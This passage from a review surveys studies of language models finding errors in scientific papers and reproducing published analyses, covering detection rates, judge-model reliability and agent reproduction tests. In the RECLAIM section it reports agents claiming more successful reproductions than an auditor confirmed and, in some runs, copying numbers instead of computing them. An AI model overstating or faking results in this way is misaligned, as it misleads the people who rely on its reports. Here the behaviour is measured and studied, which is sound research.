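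Zubeldia and colleagues used Skepthical's mathematics module to decide whether each mathematics flag was right. The same software had raised Skepthical's own mathematics flags, so it would tend to confirm them. It could also count a competitor's correct flag as false if it misread the equation. This could make Skepthical's share of false mathematics flags look lower than it is, and it casts some doubt on the 67%.

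False flags were also much harder to judge than detections. Judge models' verdicts correlated at 0.90 to 0.93 when they compared a review with the list of planted errors, but at only 0.32 to 0.58 when they decided whether a general flag on a clean copy was justified. The gap is expected because only the first task has an answer key, but it means the recall figures are considerably more reliable than the false-flag figures.

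### Clinical trials that 607 people had reviewed

The highest scores come from medicine. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008), researchers gave 607 reviewers three papers about clinical trials without telling them that the papers contained planted errors, such as a flawed procedure for randomly assigning patients to groups. The preprint *Large language models detect methodological errors that human peer review misses in clinical trials*, published in October 2026 by a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California, extends the experiment to 15 language models.

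According to Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, a Polish news report, Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the errors in the 2008 papers, while the human reviewers had found 27%. The team also tested the models on 58 trials published in 2026, and the best result was 99%. Гоменюк (2026), in *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*, reports that the 15 models ranged from 53% to 99%, so even the lowest score was about twice the human reviewers' 27%.

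The comparison is unfair to the human reviewers, and the team partly acknowledges this. Nobody had asked the 2008 reviewers to list every error. A reviewer who finds that patients in a trial weren't assigned properly has enough reason to reject the paper and may stop there. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who also worked on FLAWS, raised this objection in comments to *Science* quoted by Geekweek, saying that a language model doesn't stop looking. The models can also draw on current guidelines for reporting trials, some of which were not yet in common use in 2008.

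Journals also usually ask more than one person to review a paper. If three reviewers each found 27% of the errors independently, together they would find 61% (1 − 0.73³). The real share would probably be lower, because some errors are easier to see than others and reviewers would tend to find the same ones. The 27% is a fair estimate of the share of errors reported in one ordinary review, which matters to an editor, but a poor measure of what a reviewer could find when asked to look for every error.

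Another objection is that the models might have memorised the 2008 papers or discussions of them. The 2026 trials are a good answer to this, since most appeared after the models' training had ended and the models had no internet access during the test. They don't completely settle it, because the new trials contained the same 14 types of error as the old papers, and a model that had learned the list from the 2008 study could look for those errors in any trial. A model that reliably checks for 14 common flaws is still useful to an editor, however it learned them.

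Anthropic developed both judges, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, as well as the winning model. Гоменюк reports that the judges scored the reviews against a fixed answer key without being told who wrote them. A judge might still recognise the style of a related model, but favouritism can't explain much of the main result, since OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol reached 94%.

The 30 preprints also showed no sign that judges favor reviewers from their own company. Zubeldia and colleagues compared how often each judge credited its own company's reviewers with a detection and how often the other two judges credited those same reviewers. On astrophysics, the rate was 1.4 points lower on average when the judge and reviewer came from the same company, and on machine learning there was no clear difference. The study used older models, but the task was the same one of matching a review to a list of known errors.

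Rust's team also ran the models on unaltered trials. The models reported faults in 14% to 29% of cases, according to Geekweek, but it doesn't explain whether a case is a whole paper or one possible error in a paper, so the share of papers wrongly flagged is unclear. If a case is a paper, the models flagged at most 29% of unaltered trials, which is surprisingly few. If it is one of the 14 types of error, they wrongly reported two to four errors per paper on average, assuming that the unaltered trials had none.

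The second reading would also lower the weaker scores. A model that reports a given fault in 29% of trials where it is absent will sometimes get credit for finding a planted error by chance. Correcting for this would lower the 96% score only to 94%, but the weakest model's score would drop from 53% to 34%.

Some of those reports were probably right. The most frequent complaint about the unaltered trials, including some in leading medical journals, was that the results did not adequately support the conclusions. That is a matter of judgement, and a trial can have this fault without anyone planting it. The 14% to 29% can't be converted into a false-flag share without checking which complaints were justified.

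Rust has said that he no longer intends to review papers without AI, and that leaving the assessment of medical research to people alone is becoming dangerous and unethical. His results are good evidence for reviewing with AI, but his claim about relying on people alone depends more on a comparison with reviewers who had a different task.

### Studies with lower scores

Alharbi got much worse results from two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, which were already old when the study appeared in 2026. The test used 55 submissions to a machine-learning conference, which contained 145 planted errors. When asked for an ordinary review, the models found 12.1% of the errors. They found 22.2% when also told to check the abstract against the results and the text against the figures.

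The models did best on statistical claims that contradicted themselves. For instance, Alharbi added "(p = 0.08)" to a claim that one method "significantly outperforms" another. With the ordinary prompt, Pixtral-Large caught 67% to 71% of such errors and Qwen 17% to 28%. For numbers that conflicted with a table or another section, Pixtral-Large caught 20% to 36% and Qwen at most 3%. Neither model caught any case where the text reversed the direction of a trend.

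The p-value error contradicts the sentence it appears in, so a model can catch it from that sentence alone, but a reversed trend may seem correct until someone compares it with the table. The models found fewer errors when they were given the figures as well as the text. When they had only the text, half of their reviews described figures they had never received.

Pixtral-Large may have had an advantage over Qwen because it also proposed the planted errors and judged which ones the reviews had found. Alharbi rechecked 63 of its judgments and disagreed with about five. The study used its clean copies to compare review scores but did not count false flags on them.

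Xi and colleagues used GPT 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to write errors that invalidate a paper's main claims, which gave them 713 papers with one planted error each. They then asked five models to rank the passages most likely to contain an error. A model succeeded if the planted error was in its top three passages or, by a looser standard, its top ten.

| Model | Error in first three passages | Error in first ten passages |
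|---|---|---|
| GPT 5 | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.7% | 19.8% |

GPT 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two models that wrote the errors, came first and last, so writing them gave no obvious advantage. The ten-passage score is also a poor guide to how much work a user would have. If GPT 5 listed ten passages for every paper, only about 4% of them contained the planted error, and someone would have to read the others to find out whether they were real errors or false flags.

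*Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2025) reaches the conclusion in its title by a different method. Dycke and Gurevych planted logical errors in papers, had models review them, and used a text classifier to measure how far the reviews' focus shifted to the soundness of the work. Xi and colleagues object that this does not show whether a model can locate the error. A review might identify the flaw in one accurate sentence, which an auditor would count as a success, and otherwise read much like the review of the clean copy.

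*PaperAudit-Bench* (2026) includes an error detector built on Qwen3-14B, a small open model. In the tests by Zubeldia and colleagues, it found 2% to 3% of the planted errors. OpenReviewer-8B, trained on about 79,000 conference reviews, found 1% to 2%. Both did only slightly better on machine-learning papers, the field they were built for, than on astrophysics papers. Training a small model on human reviews evidently does more to teach it to write like a reviewer than to check a paper.

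### Why the results range from 1% to 99%

The lowest and highest scores differ widely between four of these studies:

| Study | Planted errors | Lowest share found | Highest share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rust's team | Methodological flaws in clinical trials | 53% | 99% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | Errors in numbers, mathematics, citations and text | 1% | 81% |
| Xi and colleagues, first ten passages | Errors that invalidate a main claim | 20% | 39% |
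| Alharbi | Contradictions within the paper | 6% | 25% |

Newer models are one reason detection rates differ between experiments. Xi and colleagues first tried Claude Sonnet 3.7, which often found no errors, and then switched to Sonnet 4.5. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, also a recent model, found only 11% to 12% of the errors in the 30 preprints when given the short prompt, about the same share as the much older models in Alharbi's study.

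The prompt explains much of that. Gemini's score on the machine-learning papers rose from 11% to 51% when the prompt specified what to check. Xi and colleagues describe a similar effect in an early experiment from 2023, *ReviewerGPT?*, in which GPT-4 struggled to find planted errors in 13 short papers when asked for a review but did better when asked to look for errors. If a chatbot is asked only to "review this paper" and reports no problems with the numbers, that is weak evidence that the numbers are correct.

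Detection rates can depend as much on the type of error as on the choice of model. In astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 with the short prompt found 80% of the numerical errors but only 22% of the citation errors. An average detection rate across types therefore depends on how many of each type the researchers planted. Zubeldia and colleagues planted nearly equal numbers of four types, which is convenient for comparing reviewers, but there is no reason to expect the same mixture in ordinary papers.

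Scoring rules can change models' scores and their ranking. In FLAWS, allowing models to flag ten passages instead of three doubled GPT 5's score, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gained only four points and fell behind Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Better models can't fully explain the high clinical-trial scores, because even the weakest of the 15 models found 53% of the errors, and the open models found 66% to 89%. The errors were probably also easier to find. Clinical trials follow strict and familiar rules, as Geekweek points out, so a reviewer can check how any trial assigned patients to groups and whether it had ethical approval. To find an error that invalidates the main claim of a machine-learning paper, a reviewer has to follow that paper's argument.

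## Tests on errors that people had already found

Researchers can test auditors on papers whose authors have admitted a mistake, rather than on papers with planted errors. These are errors that authors really make, and many affect a whole argument because nobody noticed them in time. But they are a selected sample, because someone had to find each error and it had to matter enough for the authors to respond. The same papers may also contain unrecorded errors, so an auditor's correct flag can be counted as false.

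### Errors that led to corrections and retractions

Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, introduced SPOT, a set of 83 papers with 91 errors that led to a published correction or a retraction. They started from PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published research, and a collection of papers withdrawn from the preprint site arXiv. A first automated filter left 27,233 comments that pointed to a specific place in a paper. Son and colleagues then dropped papers from before 2024, errors that a reader couldn't detect from the paper alone, and errors that the original authors had not acknowledged.

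Of the 91 errors in SPOT, 37 are in equations or proofs, 27 are reused or manipulated images, and 18 are values that differ between text, tables and figures. Only four involve misused statistics or an unsuitable test. Reused images were so common at first that the researchers removed many to keep them from dominating. The counts therefore don't show how common each type of error is.

Ten models read each paper, including its figures, and reported every error they could find. A reported error counted as correct only if it gave the location of a known error and GPT-4.1 judged that it described the same error. OpenAI's o3 did best, with 21.1% recall and 6.1% precision. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the second-highest recall, 10.1%, with 3.1% precision. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so these scores are now mainly of historical interest.

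Each model read every paper eight times, and Son and colleagues report that the runs rarely rediscovered the same errors. For o3, the runs overlapped more than that suggests. By a slightly different count, it found 18.4% of the errors in one run and 37.8% in at least one of four. If every error had the same 18.4% chance of being found in each run, four runs would have found 56%, so some errors must have been much easier for o3 to find than others. The results by type confirm this. In four runs, o3 found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the reused images.

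Some errors were hard to find because the papers were long. For 36 errors outside mathematics that were visible on a single page, the researchers also gave the models only that page. Recall rose by 13.5 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and by 8.5 for o3.

### Later scores on SPOT

Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) divides a paper into sections and reviews each one in depth. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested it on 26 mathematics and computer-science papers from SPOT that together contain 29 errors in equations or proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 errors (55.2%) in a single attempt, while PAT, using the same model, found 26 (89.7%).

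Jayaram and colleagues list these results next to the original best score of 21.1%, but that score covers all 91 errors, including the images on which o3 scored zero. On the 48 errors detectable from the text alone, o3 had already reached 34.6%. The new grader was also more lenient, accepting any description logically equivalent to the listed error, although one of the researchers checked every grade. Jayaram and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are not directly comparable. Newer models are probably much better at finding mathematical errors, though not by as much as the jump from 21.1% to 55.2% suggests.

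The comparison between PAT and Gemini alone is fairer because both had the same papers and the same grader. But PAT used far more computation than a single attempt, and in the original study, giving o3 four attempts instead of one roughly doubled its score. PAT also searches Google while writing its review, and the reasons for withdrawing a paper are often public, so in principle it could have found some of the answers online.

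The PAT test also has no reported precision. Jayaram and colleagues themselves point out that if a model lists ten problems per attempt and has a 10% chance of including a critical error, someone may have to read about 100 problems to find one critical error.

### How an incomplete answer key lowers precision

SPOT's measure of precision counts any flag that doesn't match a listed error as false, even if it identifies a real mistake, so even a perfect auditor could score badly. Judging from its scores, o3 matched about 19 of the 91 listed errors and raised roughly 315 flags, or nearly four per paper. If it had found all 91 errors with the same number of flags, its precision would still have been 29%.

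Son and colleagues argue that such cases are rare. They had experts examine the unmatched flags on a few papers, and only one flag was a real error. Gemini 2.5 Pro had flagged a surface area given in square centimetres per gram instead of square metres per gram, which made the value 10,000 times too small.

Most of the other flags came from misunderstandings. For example, o3 reported a contradiction between an acid concentration of 0.2 and a recommended range of 0.006 to 0.016, but the first figure was for the acid before mixing and the second for the final mixture. In another paper, the software that converted the PDF to text had dropped symbols from the equations, and both models reported the damage as the authors' mistakes. The paper's authors had withdrawn it because of an error, but o3 found no errors in it after the researchers repaired the text.

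So o3's low precision was at least partly due to false alarms. But a few papers are weak evidence that the list of errors is complete, and Son and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion of limitations that it may omit some real errors.

Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, collected 1,225 papers withdrawn from arXiv whose authors had named the error, and used 245 of them as a test. About 81% were in mathematics or physics. Each model could report up to five problems per paper, and o3 included the authors' stated error for 48.2% of papers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so for only 11.0%, largely because it reported no problems in 65% of papers.

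Zhang and Abernethy estimated precision by having two judge models check each flag against the paper itself, whether or not the flag matched the authors' comment. The table compares ways of scoring o3's roughly 1,180 flags. The first row is a rough calculation that assumes one matching flag for each paper where o3 found the stated error.

| What makes a flag count as right | o3's precision |
|---|---|
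| It matches the error the authors named | about 10% |
| Both judge models accept it | 29.5% |
| The o3 judge accepts it | 36.9% |
| The Gemini 2.5 Pro judge accepts it | 55.0% |

Both judges accepted 350 flags, roughly 230 more than the number that matched the authors' comments. Many of the extra flags could be real errors that the authors never mentioned, perhaps because one fatal flaw was reason enough to withdraw the paper. They could also be false alarms that both judges wrongly accepted, since no human expert checked them. Bianchi and colleagues confirmed most of their checker's flags by hand, but they used a newer model on different papers.

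The judges also disagreed about how many of the listed errors o3 had found. The figure was 80.4% according to the Gemini judge and 50.2% according to the o3 judge. In one case, a model had reported a missing factor in an unnumbered equation, and the authors' comment mentioned an error in equation 13. The Gemini judge rated it "extremely likely" that these were the same equation. Zhang and Abernethy required both judges to agree, which guards against one lenient judge, but both judges could still make the same mistake.

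Gemini may have favoured its own work as well. As a judge, it accepted 71% of the flags raised by an earlier version of Gemini and 55% of those raised by o3, while the o3 judge accepted 40% and 37% respectively. But the Gemini flags may also have been better, since there were fewer of them.

### "Clear errors" in most published articles

Tests on withdrawn papers can't measure specificity, because they include no error-free papers. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) provides some evidence from ordinary articles. Thelwall asked three open models whether articles from eight journals published by MDPI contained clear errors in the design or application of their methods, and told the models to leave out errors they were unsure about.

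The last column below gives an upper limit on each model's specificity, assuming that half of the articles contain no clear error. For example, Gemma left only 1.1% of articles unflagged. Even if all of those were error-free, it would have cleared only 2.3% of the error-free articles.

| Model | Articles with a usable answer | Answered "yes" | Highest possible specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 25,916 | 80% | 41% |
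| GPT-OSS 120B | 33,921 | 89% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 33,879 | 99% | 2% |

Nobody knows how many of the articles are error-free, but Gemma's specificity would be poor under almost any assumption. If only a fifth were error-free, it would be at most 6%. The upper limits for the other two models depend much more on the share of error-free articles.

In the journal *Humanities*, Gemma reported clear errors in 97% of articles and GPT-OSS in 58%. Gemma therefore reported a clear error in at least 470 articles where GPT-OSS reported none, and one of the two models is wrong about each of these articles. Across the eight journals, the share of articles with reported clear errors depended more on the model than on the journal.

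Thelwall looked at the claims for 30 articles. Some were wrong, and others were correct but concerned minor errors, such as a missing decimal point. Two were plausible but too complex for him to be sure about. A yes-or-no answer from these models is therefore of little use for deciding which papers to investigate. The prompt may have made a yes more likely, because it also included a request for a description of the errors and a quotation. The results apply only to these three models, which are much weaker than the best available in 2026.

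If models memorized during training that a paper was retracted, they might also have memorized why, which would inflate their scores in the tests on withdrawn papers. In the main part of the same study, Thelwall gave the three models the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent retracted articles, and they failed to identify 82% to 88% of the articles as retracted. This makes it less likely that memorization explains much of o3's success in the study by Zhang and Abernethy, though o3 may have memorized more than these open models.

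### Feedback on statistics exam answers

Students' answers also contain mistakes that nobody planted, and the lecturer knows the right answers. *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) examines a mock statistics exam that 70 students at LMU Munich took in January 2024. A 2023 version of GPT-4 used the lecturer's solutions to write feedback on their answers. One researcher read all 2,389 pieces of feedback, and a second checked those the first had marked as wrong or misleading.

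They found errors in 167 pieces of feedback, or 7.0%. Of these, 137 were on incorrect student answers and 30 on correct ones, giving error rates of about 11% and 2.6%. The difference is plausible because the model has to explain what went wrong in an incorrect answer but can largely repeat the solution for a correct one. The true rates could be somewhat higher, since the second reader didn't look for errors that the first had missed.

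A typical mistake involved a variable called "children in the household", which was 1 for households with any children and 0 for those without. In 30 pieces of feedback, GPT-4 treated it as the number of children. If a regression showed that the variable lowers holiday spending by €200, this would mean that households with children spend €200 less than those without. On GPT-4's reading, they would spend €200 less per child, so a family with three children would spend €600 less. An auditor that made this mistake could flag a correct sentence in a paper as wrong and give a convincing explanation.

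The most common mistake, with 34 cases, was using a table from an earlier part of the exercise instead of the new one. In another question, the lecturer's solution gave the answer as 30 cents, and GPT-4 told ten students that their answer of 0.3021 euros was wrong, although that was also an acceptable way of writing it. A judge model that compares flags with a list of known errors can make the same kind of mistake.

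Giving feedback on the exam was easier than finding errors in a paper, because the questions were introductory and GPT-4 had the solutions. It still gave wrong explanations, so supplying an answer key does not make a judge model reliable. Newer models may well make fewer of these mistakes.

### What known and planted errors can each show

Known errors test whether an auditor can follow a mistake through a whole argument, which simple edits to a finished paper rarely do. One withdrawn mathematics paper in SPOT had a gap in its central reasoning that invalidated most of its results. o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged problems only in the one section that the gap did not affect, where the experts found no real mistake.

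A model could also spot a planted error by its awkward wording, without understanding the error itself. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) used language models to plant 1,164 contradictions in conference papers and had people rate a sample of 50. The raters judged that 34% of the sample did not fit coherently with the surrounding sentences and that 8% sounded obviously AI-generated.

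Planted errors are better for measuring how an auditor performs on a particular type of mistake, because researchers can make as many as they need. SPOT has only four statistical errors, so if an auditor found two of them, its true recall for that type could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 85%. With planted errors, researchers also have a clean copy of each paper and can add new ones whenever a new model appears. These errors won't be described in a public withdrawal notice, although Teo and colleagues note that a system could find the original paper online and compare the two versions.

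Tests on known errors are also a poor measure of how many mistakes an auditor finds that people miss, because people have already found every error in the test. Researchers can plant errors that human readers would overlook, but they don't know how often authors make such errors. Litvak would weight the scores for each type of error by how often it occurs in a random sample of empirical papers. To measure that frequency, people would have to look for every error in those papers, including the kinds that reviewers and authors usually miss.

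## Re-running published analyses with AI

Most of the auditors in the last two sections worked only from a paper's text. An auditor that also has the data can try to reproduce the published result. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* describes a 12-week project in which AI agents wrote 936 studies. It reports that reviews that included running the code and data caught flaws that text-only AI reviews had missed.

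When an AI agent fails to reproduce a published result, the paper may be wrong, the agent may have made a mistake, or the paper may have left out necessary information. A count of failed reproductions doesn't separate these causes.

### How an agent reproduces a result

Suppose an agent receives the invented sleep study with its data file, and has to reproduce the reported t(28) = 2.20.

1. The agent reads the paper and decides which result to reproduce. The paper has three memory tests, so the agent might pick the wrong one.
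2. It finds the data and the right variables. The file might have columns called mem1, mem2 and mem3, with nothing to show which test is which.
3. It writes the code. This means deciding whom to exclude, which test to run and what to adjust for, and the paper may not settle every choice.
4. It runs the code. A missing software package or an unreadable file can stop the work here.
5. It compares its result with the published one. The two may need converting to the same scale, and someone has to decide how close is close enough.

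*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 100 machine-learning papers from the NeurIPS 2025 conference. Each agent had one run per paper to reproduce a single result, using the paper and any code, data and trained models its authors had released. A language model labelled what happened in each of the 400 runs. The table sorts those labels by the five steps.

| Step | What happened | Runs |
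|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim | The agent ran the wrong experiment | 46 |
| 2. Data | The agent measured the wrong released material, such as the wrong trained model | 38 |
| 3. Code | The agent rewrote the method without checking it against the paper's numbers | 63 |
| 4. Run | The agent never started an experiment | 13 |
| 4. Run | The software would not install or build | 24 |
| 4. Run | The run failed before producing any number | 31 |
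| 5. Comparison | The agent copied a number that came with the released code | 9 |
| 5. Comparison | The agent followed the method, but its result was too far off | 76 |
| 5. Comparison | The agent reproduced the result | 72 |
| | No label | 28 |

The best agent reproduced 41% of papers when the authors had released code, data and trained models, and 27% when it had to train the model itself. No agent reproduced more than 15% without the authors' code. A lack of computing time rarely caused the failures, since the average failed run used only 29% of its allowance. The four agents did not include any version of Claude, GPT or Gemini, so these rates are weak evidence of how well the strongest systems would do.

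Agents' own reports of success are unreliable. The four agents claimed 128 reproductions, but an auditor model that traced each number back to the code that produced it confirmed 73. The weakest agent claimed 43, and the auditor confirmed 10. The strongest undercounted, claiming 19 when the auditor confirmed 27. Hans and Bilionis (2026) point out in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* that a prompt alone does not reliably make an agent check that its evidence supports a paper's claims, so their software has the agent record evidence for each claim separately.

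### Paper error, agent error or missing information

Suppose the agent gets t(25) = 1.60 from the sleep data instead of the published t(28) = 2.20. The degrees of freedom show that it analysed 27 people instead of 30. The agent had dropped three people who missed a session, and when it puts them back it gets exactly t(28) = 2.20, so the published analysis evidently included them. Whether the agent or the authors made the mistake depends on the paper's wording.

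| What the paper says about missed sessions | Cause of the mismatch |
|---|---|
| "We analysed everyone" | The agent ignored an instruction |
| "We excluded people who missed a session" | The paper's result does not come from its stated method |
| Nothing | The paper left out a choice that changes the result |

The authors' code, if available, is the quickest way to find such a difference. If it gives the published 2.20 on the original data, the agent can compare it with its own code line by line. If it gives another number, the error is probably in the paper, although a newer software version or a random step in the analysis can also change the result.

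When the original code is unavailable, it helps to check the sample size and group averages before the final result. An agent that finds 27 people where the paper reports 30 can start by looking at exclusions. Salunkhe and colleagues found that agents that successfully rebuilt a method tended to check the rebuilt part against a number in the paper before running the full experiment.

Trying alternative analyses until one matches the published result is riskier. Гоменюк describes an astronomy study, *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge*, in which agents ran 12 versions of one published analysis, with different rules for selecting objects, masking parts of the sky and correcting the measured parallaxes. A star's parallax is its apparent shift against more distant objects, which astronomers use to calculate its distance. The versions' estimates of one length ranged from 2.16 to 3.53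 kiloparsecs, and only one matched the published value of about 2.70.

If the 12 results had fallen at random within that range, there would have been about a 60% chance of at least one landing within 0.05 of the published value. The match is more convincing here because the researchers fixed all 12 versions in advance and the crucial setting was stated in the paper. That setting added 0.02 milliarcseconds to each parallax. Distance in kiloparsecs is 1 divided by parallax in milliarcseconds, so for a star with a parallax of 0.30 the correction changes the distance from 3.33 to 3.13 kiloparsecs.

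The agents had read about this correction but did not recognise that it mattered until they saw its effect on the result. The researchers distinguish this failure from a calculation error or an incomplete method section. The agent is still at fault, because the paper contained the information. The same study tested 13 astronomy papers from *Nature* and found that 11 had ambiguities that left the steps of the analysis uncertain, so missing information is common even in prominent papers.

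### An experiment with 103 teams

Testing an agent on results that people have already reproduced can show how often the agent is at fault. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, published in *PNAS*. They randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a social science article, look for coding errors and carry out two robustness checks, which are extra analyses that test whether a result survives a reasonable change in method.

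Human-only teams could not use AI, while AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT however they liked. Members of AI-led teams were not supposed to read the article, code or data. Instead, they uploaded the files to ChatGPT and followed its guidance.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average time to reproduce them | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
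| Major coding errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor coding errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed at least one good robustness check | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |
| Reported running at least one good check | 94% | 94% | 57% |

A major error was one that could affect the claims being tested, such as a wrongly defined variable or two datasets merged incorrectly. Human-only teams found more than twice as many of these as AI-assisted teams. A few teams that found many errors may account for much of that gap, because the counts varied widely between teams. The gap has p = .049 in a simple comparison and p = .006 after adjusting for the event, the software and the researchers' seniority. The difference in minor errors could easily be due to chance.

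The organisers had chosen studies with coding errors they already knew about, and the average team missed 85% of those errors. By a rough calculation from the published averages, human-only teams missed about 78%, AI-assisted teams 82% and AI-led teams 93%.

Brodeur and colleagues found no evidence that AI-led teams reported more false errors than other teams. But AI-led teams reported far fewer real errors, so a larger share of the errors they reported was probably false. A rough calculation suggests the share was about half, compared with about a fifth for human-only teams. These figures could be quite inaccurate because the estimates for false errors are imprecise.

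Nearly all the human-only teams reproduced results from studies with known coding errors. They could do this because reproducing a result meant running the original code, errors included, and getting the published numbers.

### What a 2024 experiment says about newer models

The teams worked between February and November 2024, using GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The 37% figure is therefore out of date as a measure of what AI can reproduce, although the article appeared in 2026. ChatGPT could run Python code, but the studies used the statistics programs R or Stata, so team members often had to copy code and error messages between ChatGPT and those programs. Coding agents now open files and run programs themselves.

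In 2026, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues used CORE-Bench Hard, a test of whether agents can re-run released scientific code, as their example of a benchmark where accuracy has reached its ceiling. They argue that such benchmarks are still useful, for instance for studying how reliable agents are and whether agents take shortcuts. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Code and Codex reproduced a large share of findings when they had the data and code, and did considerably better than earlier agents.

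Claude Code also did substantially better than Codex. Both had the same materials, so when only one reproduced a result, the other's failure was due to the agent rather than the paper. Comparing two agents therefore gives a minimum for the share of failures caused by the agents, without anyone repeating the analysis by hand.

It is less clear whether AI-assisted teams would still find fewer major errors with a better model. If they relied on ChatGPT instead of reading the code, a better model might find those errors for them, or it might encourage them to check even less. The transcripts contain little evidence that they relied on it too much. AI-assisted teams that used ChatGPT more also found more errors, though the difference was not statistically significant.

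Three of the experiment's organisers had reproduced every selected result beforehand, with only small changes such as updating file paths. Whichever model an AI-led team used, its failure to reproduce a result therefore couldn't be blamed on the paper and wasn't evidence against the result.

When an agent fails to reproduce a paper that nobody has checked, the chance that the paper is at fault depends on how often the agent succeeds on papers with reproducible results. The table uses a hypothetical set of 100 papers, in which 90 have reproducible results and the agent never reproduces the other ten.

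| Agent's success rate on reproducible results | Failures in 100 papers | Share of failures that are the paper's fault |
|---|---|---|
| 37% (the AI-led teams) | 67 | 15% |
| 91% (the AI-assisted teams) | 18 | 55% |
| 99% | 11 | 92% |

At the AI-led teams' success rate, about six in seven failures would be false alarms. An agent with that success rate could still save money, because people would need to repeat only the analyses it failed to reproduce. Brodeur and colleagues cite an average cost of about $365 for reproducing one study at ten leading economics journals.

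### An agent with the data and a claim

The teams in that experiment had the original authors' code. Holtdirk and colleagues withheld such code from their agent, so it had to write its own. They used 180 studies from psychology, economics and political science, published between 2009 and 2018, and registered their plan in June 2026 before running the main analysis. For each study, they gave the agent a dataset, the paper and a short claim in plain language, and told it to run one reasonable analysis of that claim. The agent did this five times per study.

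Holtdirk and colleagues converted the results to Cohen's d, the effect size used in the sleep study, and averaged the five runs. They counted an effect size as recovered if this average was within 0.05 of the original. For the sleep study's d of 0.80, an average from 0.75 to 0.85 would count. They also reported a looser standard of 0.20.

| Model | Within 0.05 | Within 0.20 | Same conclusion as the paper |
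|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24% | 50% | 80% |
| GPT-5.5 | 34% | 58% | 81% |
| GLM-5.1 | 31% | 55% | 83% |

These percentages exclude studies for which a model produced no usable effect size. Claude Opus 4.7, the main model, produced none for 11 of the 180 studies.

The 24% figure underestimates how often the agent can reproduce a result from the original data. For some studies the original data were unavailable, so the agent analysed data from a later replication with new participants. In those cases, the effect size may have differed because the new participants responded differently.

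The 82 studies that human analysts had also reanalysed are a better guide to how well Claude Opus 4.7 reproduces published results, because the original data were available for most of them. In this group, the model came within 0.05 of the original effect size in 40% of studies and reached the paper's conclusion in 95%. Subtracting these studies from the totals gives rates of only about 9% and about two thirds for the other 87.

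| 82 studies with human reanalyses | Claude Opus 4.7 | Human analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Within 0.05 of the original effect size | 40% | 28% |
| Within 0.20 | 65% | 66% |
| Same conclusion as the paper | 95% | 83% |

Holtdirk and colleagues caution against concluding that the model is the better analyst. The human analysts were free to choose any defensible method, and the repeated analyses by AI agents showed that such methods can give quite different results. In contrast, the model was instructed to follow the paper's methods section. Its effect sizes correlated moderately with the original ones (0.46) and hardly at all with the human analysts' (0.11).

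A more basic weakness of the 95% score is that it doesn't show whether the agent can reject a wrong conclusion. Every claim stated that an effect existed in a particular direction, and the agent could see the paper that made it, so an agent that always agreed with the paper would have scored 100%. To test for that ability, researchers would need to include some claims that they know the data don't support.

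There is little sign that the agent copied results. Its instructions prohibited copying, and when Holtdirk and colleagues asked the model to recall effect sizes without the data, it identified 14 of the 180 papers as familiar but recalled none of their effect sizes to within 0.20. They also found no signs of copying in its reasoning. Copying did occur in nine runs in the study by Salunkhe and colleagues.

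### What extra context changed

Holtdirk and colleagues expected a fuller description of the method to bring the agent closer to the original result. They compared the full paper with a version without the methods section and with the abstract alone.

| What the agent received besides the data and claim | Within 0.05 | Within 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Full paper | 24% | 50% |
| Paper without its methods section | 24% | 52% |
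| Abstract only | 22% | 46% |

The differences could easily be due to chance. Holtdirk and colleagues suggest that the agent chooses a plausible analysis based on the claim and the structure of the dataset, and that further details then have little influence. If so, the agent caused some of the mismatches by not following the original analysis as the paper described it. The methods sections may also have lacked the details that mattered.

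The test had a limited chance of detecting a benefit because, for studies with data from new people, even a perfect description of the method would often not recover the original effect size. Limiting the comparison to studies with their original data would be more informative.

Telling the agent to be supportive or sceptical made little difference. The agent reached the paper's conclusion in 82% of studies with the supportive prompt and 77% with the sceptical one.

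### Mistakes in comparing the results

Some mismatches arose after the agent had finished its analysis. In nine runs, it reported the result of a rank-based test as though it were a z statistic, which produced an effect size of about 40,000. In another nine, it gave the wrong degrees of freedom for a regression, so the converted Cohen's d was wrong.

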